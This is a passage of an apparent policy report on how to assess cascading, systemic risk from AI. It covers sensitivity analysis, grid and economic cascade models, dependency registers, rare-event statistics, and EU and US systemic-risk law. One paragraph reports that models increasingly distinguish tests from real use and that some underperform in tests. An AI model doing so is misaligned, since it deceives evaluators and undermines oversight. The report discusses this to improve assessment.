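An experiment in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) supports that caution. In 91 runs, 100 language-model agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices in a simulated lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. When 20 of them received extra cash, they kept almost 97% of it. Real people usually spend much more of a windfall, so these agents would be a poor guide to how lost wages affect shops. Switching the language model also changed every outcome the researchers measured.

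### Finding the links that matter most

Sensitivity analysis varies one or more inputs at a time and records how much the result changes. The next table does this for the bank. Each safeguard halves the probability of one of the four steps, but some safeguards work only at certain times. A second tester might help only in ordinary times, because the bank moves her to urgent work in a surge. Contractors the bank calls in during surges would help only then.

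| Change | Probability of all four steps |
|---|---|
| None | 1.75% |
| Safeguard works only in ordinary times | 1.52% |
| Safeguard works only in surges | 1.10% |
| Safeguard always works | 0.88% |
| No surges | 0.51% |

The contractors reduce the risk much more than the second tester does, although she is useful for nine-tenths of the year. An analyst who used the 30% average for every step would have missed this difference.

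An input may also matter because nobody knows its value. In Wossnig's model, unemployment varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on how much of the lost work became unemployment instead of lower wages. This input also had the weakest evidence, so it is the one most worth measuring.

Murray and colleagues measured how much each input contributed to the increase in risk and, separately, how much it contributed to the uncertainty. For the increase, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among its causes. In a model that multiplies its inputs, an input's share is the logarithm of the factor by which it grew, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the risk grew. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their success rate by half, the risk triples, and the number of attackers accounts for 63% of the increase. They used a different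 measure for the uncertainty. No single input dominated either result across the nine scenarios.

Ganbold and colleagues tested equipment in a similar way. They turned 1.39 million outage records into 21 regional scenarios and ran each 30 times on a standard test grid with 118 buses and a communication network. For the three worst scenarios, they then kept one component at a time working throughout and measured how much damage this prevented. The component that prevented the most damage also ranked first by position in the network. Only one other component in the top 15 had the same place in both rankings.

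Testing combinations of failures takes far longer, because five of 118 buses can fail together in about 175 million ways. *A Machine Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks* (2026) therefore trains a faster model to predict a simulator's results. The faster model can't be more realistic than the simulator it learns from.

Sensitivity analysis can't reveal a link that the analyst left out of the model. Neither Wossnig's nor Fofanah's model includes the effect of lost wages on sales, so changing their inputs wouldn't show it. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models with different structures, since disagreement between them can reveal an assumption that affects the results.

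### What rough numbers can decide

Rankings often stay the same even when errors make the totals unreliable. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first out of three. Rough numbers can therefore help an operator choose where to add a buffer or what to measure next. In the network simulated in *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks*, the weather directly caused most of the damage, so an operator would do better to protect equipment than to stop failures from spreading, unless stopping them was much cheaper.

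Rough numbers are weak evidence that a system is safe, because a model covers only the scenarios somebody thought of and may underestimate the total risk. This matters little when an operator is comparing two safeguards for the same pathway, but a great deal when a regulator must decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. An insurer also cannot use such a total to work out how much money to set aside for a rare disaster.

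Eastwater's bank could face both kinds of decision. If the second tester and the contractors cost the same and the bank can afford only one, the contractors are the better choice as long as surges cover more than about 4% of the year, which the manager can probably establish from a few years of records. But the bank's total risk is 1.1% if surges cover 5% of the year and 3.0% if they cover 20%. If a regulator set a limit of 2%, the manager might not be able to tell from the same records whether the bank met it.

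## Why systemic risk is hard to assess and who is asked to do it

The manager of Eastwater's bank has several years of records about a single pathway, but may still be unable to tell whether the bank's risk is above or below 2%. Someone assessing how AI could disrupt a whole country has less information, because most of the pathways have never run from start to finish and the people who know about each link work for different organisations.

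### How well cascade models predict

Researchers who study power grids can check a simple model against one that includes the physics. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) did this in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* for measures based only on a grid's shape. Earlier studies using such measures had produced conflicting results about whether attacks on busy or quiet substations would do more damage.

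Hines and his co-authors took 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and removed up to ten nodes from each, at random or in a deliberate order, such as busiest first. They measured each area's connectivity loss, which is one minus the average share of the area's generators that a node can still reach. They then used a power-flow model to simulate the resulting cascade and recorded how much demand went unserved.

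Removing the ten busiest nodes blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten quietest. Averaged over many simulations, the shape of the network gave a roughly correct indication of blackout size. For individual simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was only 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. The nodes with the most links looked most important to protect when judged by connectivity loss, but the busiest nodes looked most important in the power-flow model.

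This tests one model against a better one that also makes simplifications. For example, where the data showed lines that were overloaded from the start, Hines and colleagues raised those lines' limits. In the ring of five towns, a change of that kind determined whether the cascade happened.

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed economists to compare forecasts with a real disaster. In May 2020, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021, *In and out of lockdown*) predicted that Britain's second-quarter GDP would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate of the fall was later 22.1%. The median forecast by other institutions was 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%.

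Pichler and colleagues' model is a day-by-day version of Leontief's, with 55 industries that hold inventories and hire or dismiss workers. In Leontief's original, steel mills would stop when restaurants close, because steel companies buy meals. The team therefore asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months. Steel mills, for example, need iron and energy but can manage without restaurants.

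The forecast was much less accurate for individual industries, with an average error of about 14 percentage points, so the total was right partly because errors cancelled out. It did badly on carmaking and air transport. When Pichler and colleagues later varied their assumptions, several combinations fitted the total about equally well, because a severe shock to a flexible economy has much the same effect on the total as a milder shock to a rigid one. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a model has correctly traced how the shock spread, which somebody choosing a safeguard needs to know.

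### Dependencies that nobody has recorded

A handful of AI models underpin products in health care, finance, education and other fields, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers and regulators struggle to identify all those products. A developer may know which companies pay for its model but not how they use it, and those companies' customers may not know they are using the model.

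A dependency register can fill part of this gap. Suppose 40 organisations in Eastwater each name their direct AI supplier in the register, and there are ten suppliers with four customers each. The failure of any one supplier would affect at most 10% of the organisations. Each supplier then reports which model its product runs on, and seven of the ten name the same one. A failure of that model could affect 28 organisations, or 70%.

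The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and insurers to keep similar registers of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. In November 2025, European supervisors published a first list of suppliers critical to the financial sector, which included the largest cloud companies. A national register that also covered hospitals and power companies would be more useful for tracing cascades, but it would also be a valuable target for attackers. An entry also doesn't show how much a failure would matter. A bank can manage for a week without a model that writes advertisements, but not without one that approves payments.

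### Too few disasters to count

Suppose outages cost Eastwater 1 million in an ordinary year and 1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The true average is about 11 million a year. A thirty-year record has a 74% chance of containing no bad year, and its average would then be 1 million. If it contains one bad year, its average is 34 million. Both figures are far from the true average.

Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Thirty quiet years rule out, with 95% confidence, any yearly probability above 9.5%. Four quiet years, about the time since the launch of ChatGPT, rule out only probabilities above 53%. The true probability may be far lower, but four years is too short a record to show that.

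The best remedy is to learn from the far more common cases in which something stops a failure after it starts. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. If a bank's trials catch 95% of defective patches, and its technicians find 20 a year this way, about one a year gets through. The bank can estimate this without waiting for an outage, provided it has tested how well the trials work. Near misses provide less evidence about what happens after the last safeguard fails, because by definition they stop before that point.

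Reporting on AI is still sparse, and the *International AI Safety Report* gives this as one reason why nobody can say how well current safety practices work. News coverage is a poor substitute because it can add a central bank's research plans to the data while missing a faulty patch that a technician caught. For example, OECD's *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, even though it states that no harm had occurred.

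Governments must decide how to regulate AI before they have a long enough record of its harms to judge the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may be useless or harmful and late ones may leave people unprotected. Most new technologies raise this problem, but good evidence takes longer to gather when losses depend more heavily on rare events.

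### Thresholds that stay hidden until something crosses them

Some systems recover more slowly as they approach a threshold. In Eastwater's lake, a little extra phosphorus settles out at a rate of 0.7 a year, but it also makes the mud release more phosphorus, and this effect is stronger near the threshold. When 2.8 tonnes arrive each year, each extra tonne in the water makes the mud release another 0.36 tonnes a year, so the lake recovers at a rate of only 0.34 a year. The table shows how long half of a small disturbance, such as the runoff from one storm, takes to disappear.

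| Phosphorus arriving each year | Time for half the disturbance to disappear |
|---|---|
| 1.5 tonnes | 1.1 years |
| 2.8 tonnes | 2.1 years |
| 3.0 tonnes | 4.3 years |
| 3.05 tonnes | About the threshold |

Ecologists call this critical slowing down. To use it, the town would need years of regular measurements and conditions that change slowly. It would not help with the two transformers at the power station, which behave the same whether each carries 49 or 51 megawatts, even though at 51 the loss of one brings down the other.

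A stress test can find such a threshold because somebody asks what would happen if a transformer failed. Bank supervisors similarly have banks calculate their losses in a severe recession or market crash. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts from its own collapse and looks for events that could cause it, which helps find dangers that nobody would have put into a standard scenario. Both kinds of test can find only thresholds that the underlying model contains. For example, a grid operator who relied on connectivity loss would have missed many of the worst blackouts in the simulations by Hines and colleagues.

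### People and AI systems that adapt

In March 2022 Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia, and the head of the chemicals company BASF warned that losing it could destroy the whole economy. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted that output would fall by 6–12%. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, who with several colleagues had predicted a fall of 1–3%, look back at the debate in *The Power of Substitution* (2023).

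The predictions differed mostly because of one assumption, the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily businesses replace an input that has become scarce. If σ is zero, they use every input in fixed proportions, as in Leontief's model, and a 20% cut in gas reduces output by 20%. If σ is 0.05 and gas makes up 1% of the cost of production, output becomes

[0.01 × 0.8⁻¹⁹ + 0.99]^(−1/19) ≈ 0.973

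of its former level, a loss of only 2.7%. An elasticity of 0.05 is so low that most people would call it rigid.

Russia stopped all gas deliveries at the end of August. German industry used 26% less gas than in earlier years, and households used 17% less. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production hardly changed, because companies imported the products that had become too expensive to make. GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Moll and colleagues found no evidence of substantial cascading effects.

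They are judging their own forecast, and they point out that the fall in GDP doesn't measure the cost of losing the gas, because that depends on how the economy would have done with it. They can still rule out the gloomiest predictions, since a loss of 12% would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which nobody believes. A cascade model that leaves out adaptation can therefore overstate a loss about sevenfold. Germany had months to adapt, though, while a grid operator whose automated systems fail within seconds of one another has no time to find another supplier.

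Adaptation can also make the assessment itself unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report* says models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some models have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. Companies adapt too. A bank that knows next year's test scenario can arrange its loans to do well in it, and a developer can keep a model just below the size at which a law applies. Assessors can at least make it harder to prepare for one particular test by varying their tests without notice and comparing the results with how a system behaves in real use.

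### Causes that nobody can separate afterwards

If the flood of messages from El Dorado needed a faulty line, an unnecessary setting and old equipment, then removing any one of them would have prevented all of the damage. By this measure, each cause accounts for 100% of the damage, and the three shares add up to 300%. Investigators could use Shapley values to give each cause a third of the blame, but this only divides the total and doesn't show which cause mattered most. If rushed patches caused the bank outages of November 2026, AI's share of the blame is similarly hard to determine, because the outages also depended on how quickly people chose to install the patches that AI had made urgent.

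Good logs help identify the cause of a failure, and so does planning a comparison in advance. Suppose Eastwater's bank installs a patch at 20 of its 40 branches, chosen at random, and at the other 20 a week later. If only the first group has outages in that week, the patch very likely caused them. The method fails when the effect spreads to the comparison group. If the patch overloaded a server used by all 40 branches, both groups would have outages and the patch would wrongly appear harmless.

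### Where the map ends

Germany's economy absorbed the loss of Russian gas partly by passing some of the shock to poorer countries, which an assessment of Germany alone would miss. Germany replaced some of the Russian gas with liquefied gas, which ships can deliver anywhere. European buyers pushed up the price of liquefied gas in 2022, and Pakistan and Bangladesh, which could not match it, ran short of fuel for their power stations and rationed electricity.

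Every assessment has to leave some systems out, so a careful analyst states which ones and repeats the calculation with a wider boundary to see whether the ranking of risks changes. Analysts also need people who know the systems outside that boundary. Every two years, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation runs GridEx, in which utilities, government agencies and companies from other industries, including telecoms, rehearse their response to an attack on the grid. An exercise like this can reveal that a hospital and a phone company are both relying on the same fuel truck. But it gives little idea of how likely the disaster is, and people who know they are in a rehearsal may behave more calmly than they would in a real disaster.

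### Why testing a model before release is not enough

A developer can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but the effect of those mistakes on society depends on who adopts the model and what else they use. Suppose a trading model sells its users' shares whenever prices fall by 2%, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 0.1%. If its users own 5% of the market, their sales lower prices by another 0.5%, compared with 4% if they own 40%, which is enough to trigger other traders' automatic sales. The model behaves identically in both cases, so a test before release would give the same result.

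An AI model's behaviour is hard to predict from tests. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Developers also can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. Correcting a model after many organisations have built it into their work disrupts them all.

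*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four levels at which AI can create systemic risk. The table's last column adds who would have the evidence at each level.

| Level | How the harm arises | Example | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations rely on one model, and it fails | One model's bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation | The developer and its customers |
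| Several models | Similar models fail at the same time | Trading models built on similar data all sell in a crisis | Competing developers and their customers |
| Model and platform | A platform spreads what a model produces | xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, on the social network X | The platform and the developer |
| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into important decisions | Software that directs police patrols repeats past discrimination | The institution |

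Tests before release are most useful at the first level. At the second level, no developer could run the necessary test alone, because it would need its rivals' models and a realistic idea of how their customers use them.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, its Digital Services Act (DSA) and three American state laws require companies to assess large-scale risks, but none requires anyone to trace a failure from one sector to another.

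| Law | Who has to act | Which risks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale harm specific to those models' capabilities | In force and enforceable, with a transition until August 2027 for older models |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and users of AI in listed fields, including critical infrastructure | Harm from a particular system | Postponed until December 2027 for the listed fields |
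| DSA | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Illegal content and harm to rights, elections, public security, health and minors | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Serious harm from frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
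| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Serious harm from frontier models | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

#### The European Union

Hacker and colleagues read the AI Act's definition of systemic risk as having three parts. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, for example by harming public health or fundamental rights. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning the capabilities of the most advanced models. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model to the products built on it. This definition starts from a component, the model, whereas EU financial law starts from the system and defines systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy.

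The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that these duties applied to models released from August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents and access to a model, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So far it has preferred to begin with technical discussions.

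A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. It lists five broad types of risk, including risks to public safety and to society as a whole, and tells developers to consider whether harm could compound, move fast or be hard to reverse. These are sensible questions to ask about a cascade, but the Code names only four specific systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer who concentrates on these four could easily overlook a faulty update that reaches 28 organisations in one town.

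Hacker and colleagues object most strongly to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. An older model that thousands of businesses rely on could lose its systemic-risk status when a better one appears, although its failure would do as much damage as before. Newer models also tend to make fewer false statements, so that risk is hardly specific to the frontier. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may limit the duties to some developers for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies. They want legislators to state this openly in the law, instead of defining the risk as if other models couldn't cause it.

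The DSA comes closer to what they want because a service's duties depend on how many users it has. Platforms must also examine how their own design, such as the software that recommends posts, helps harmful material spread. But the DSA doesn't cover a model used outside large platforms and search engines. When a platform contains an AI model, the AI Act generally presumes that an assessment under the DSA is enough, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform examines how the model and the platform change each other's risks. In Grok's case, a test of the chatbot alone could have shown that it would make the images, but not how far X would spread them.

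The EU has delayed the rules most relevant to this report's infrastructure pathways. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed duties for AI in listed high-risk fields from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These fields include critical infrastructure, according to Reed Smith. The National Law Review reports that the same amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of certain systems built on general-purpose models. This should make it easier for one authority to examine a model and some of its uses together.

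#### Three American states

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few specified things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chain of outages set off by a model's bad advice would not normally qualify, however large the damage, and neither would a slow loss of trust.

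New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but if the framework doesn't cover cascading failures, passing the audit is not evidence that the company has addressed them.

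Most of the frameworks that AI companies publish ignore systemic risks. The *International AI Safety Report* found that they concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own, and typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. ARI, an American advocacy group, complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Publishing the frameworks still has some value because outsiders can then criticise them.

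### Duties for companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should apply to large AI developers as a whole and be triggered by a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. The amount of computation used in training is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed later that month. Models can also improve by computing for longer when someone uses them, which a training threshold doesn't capture.

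It isn't even clear which computation to count, such as whether to include a failed training run. Legislators can revise the threshold, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that the AI Act lets the European Commission do so. But a new threshold doesn't help much if computation is the wrong thing to measure.

A duty on the company can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems. Financial services and insurance are precedents, since their products change quickly and American law often regulates the firms that sell them. The trigger for the duty would also be easier to apply, because by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

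Their proposal mainly addresses dangers from the most advanced systems, such as deception and biological weapons, and they see it as one part of AI regulation. It would improve the assessment of cascades, because a company could report which industries depend on its models as a group. It would still leave out a company that spends little on research but supplies an old model to half the country's hospitals. It also wouldn't show what happens when two developers' models fail together.

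An industry body with members from every frontier developer might be able to collect that information. Lawfare describes a proposal, under consideration in the US executive branch, for a self-regulatory organisation supervised by a government agency. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that it would stifle innovation. If the organisation collected confidential reports from all its members, it could look for mistakes that their models share.

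### Testing many firms together

Financial supervisors already test whether firms' crisis plans would work together, which no AI law requires. Suppose three funds each plan to survive a crisis by borrowing 10 million from the same bank, which will lend only 15 million in total. Each plan looks sound when tested separately, but together the funds need 30 million, twice what the bank will lend.

The Bank of England looks for such conflicts in system-wide exercises. It gives many firms the same scenario, asks what each would do, works out how their combined actions would affect prices and lending, and then asks again. In its first exercise, which involved about 50 firms and ended in 2024, some funds expected to borrow from banks that were unlikely to lend to them. The next exercise covers private markets, including the private credit funds in Citrini's story. The Bank says these markets have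 not been through a broad economic shock at their present size.

The Bank is now extending these methods to AI. In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock Amid Job Loss Fears* (2026) reported that the Bank would simulate a severe AI shock and consider adding a surge in loan defaults to its stress tests. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden's letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), rejects the committee's accusation that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She writes that the Bank is analysing AI scenarios, working with other countries' authorities to simulate when AI traders would herd, and adding AI to its tests of firms' defences against cyberattacks and breakdowns. The trade body UK Finance says the Bank is also considering tests in which many firms fail at once and have little time to respond.

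Breeden said that, as of April 2026, financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but she expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. The Bank bases this assessment on surveys, meetings with firms and its ordinary supervision. An AI developer can't use any of these sources, and neither can the AI Office unless it asks a model's users as well as its developer.

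These powers depend on decades of legislation, on firms that must answer the supervisor's questions, and on losses that everyone counts in money. Supervisors missed much of what led to the 2008 financial crisis, and banks have sometimes comfortably passed stress tests that left out the next shock. A joint test of a bank, a hospital and a power company would be even harder to run, because they answer to different authorities and have no common measure for comparing an hour without electricity with a postponed operation.

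In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier that financial firms share as a critical third party, which lets the financial authorities oversee the services it provides to the sector. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026, but in April the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had designated none. Designation would let the Bank of England examine the model that Eastwater's bank rents, but the hospital that rents the same model would still have to put its own questions to the supplier.
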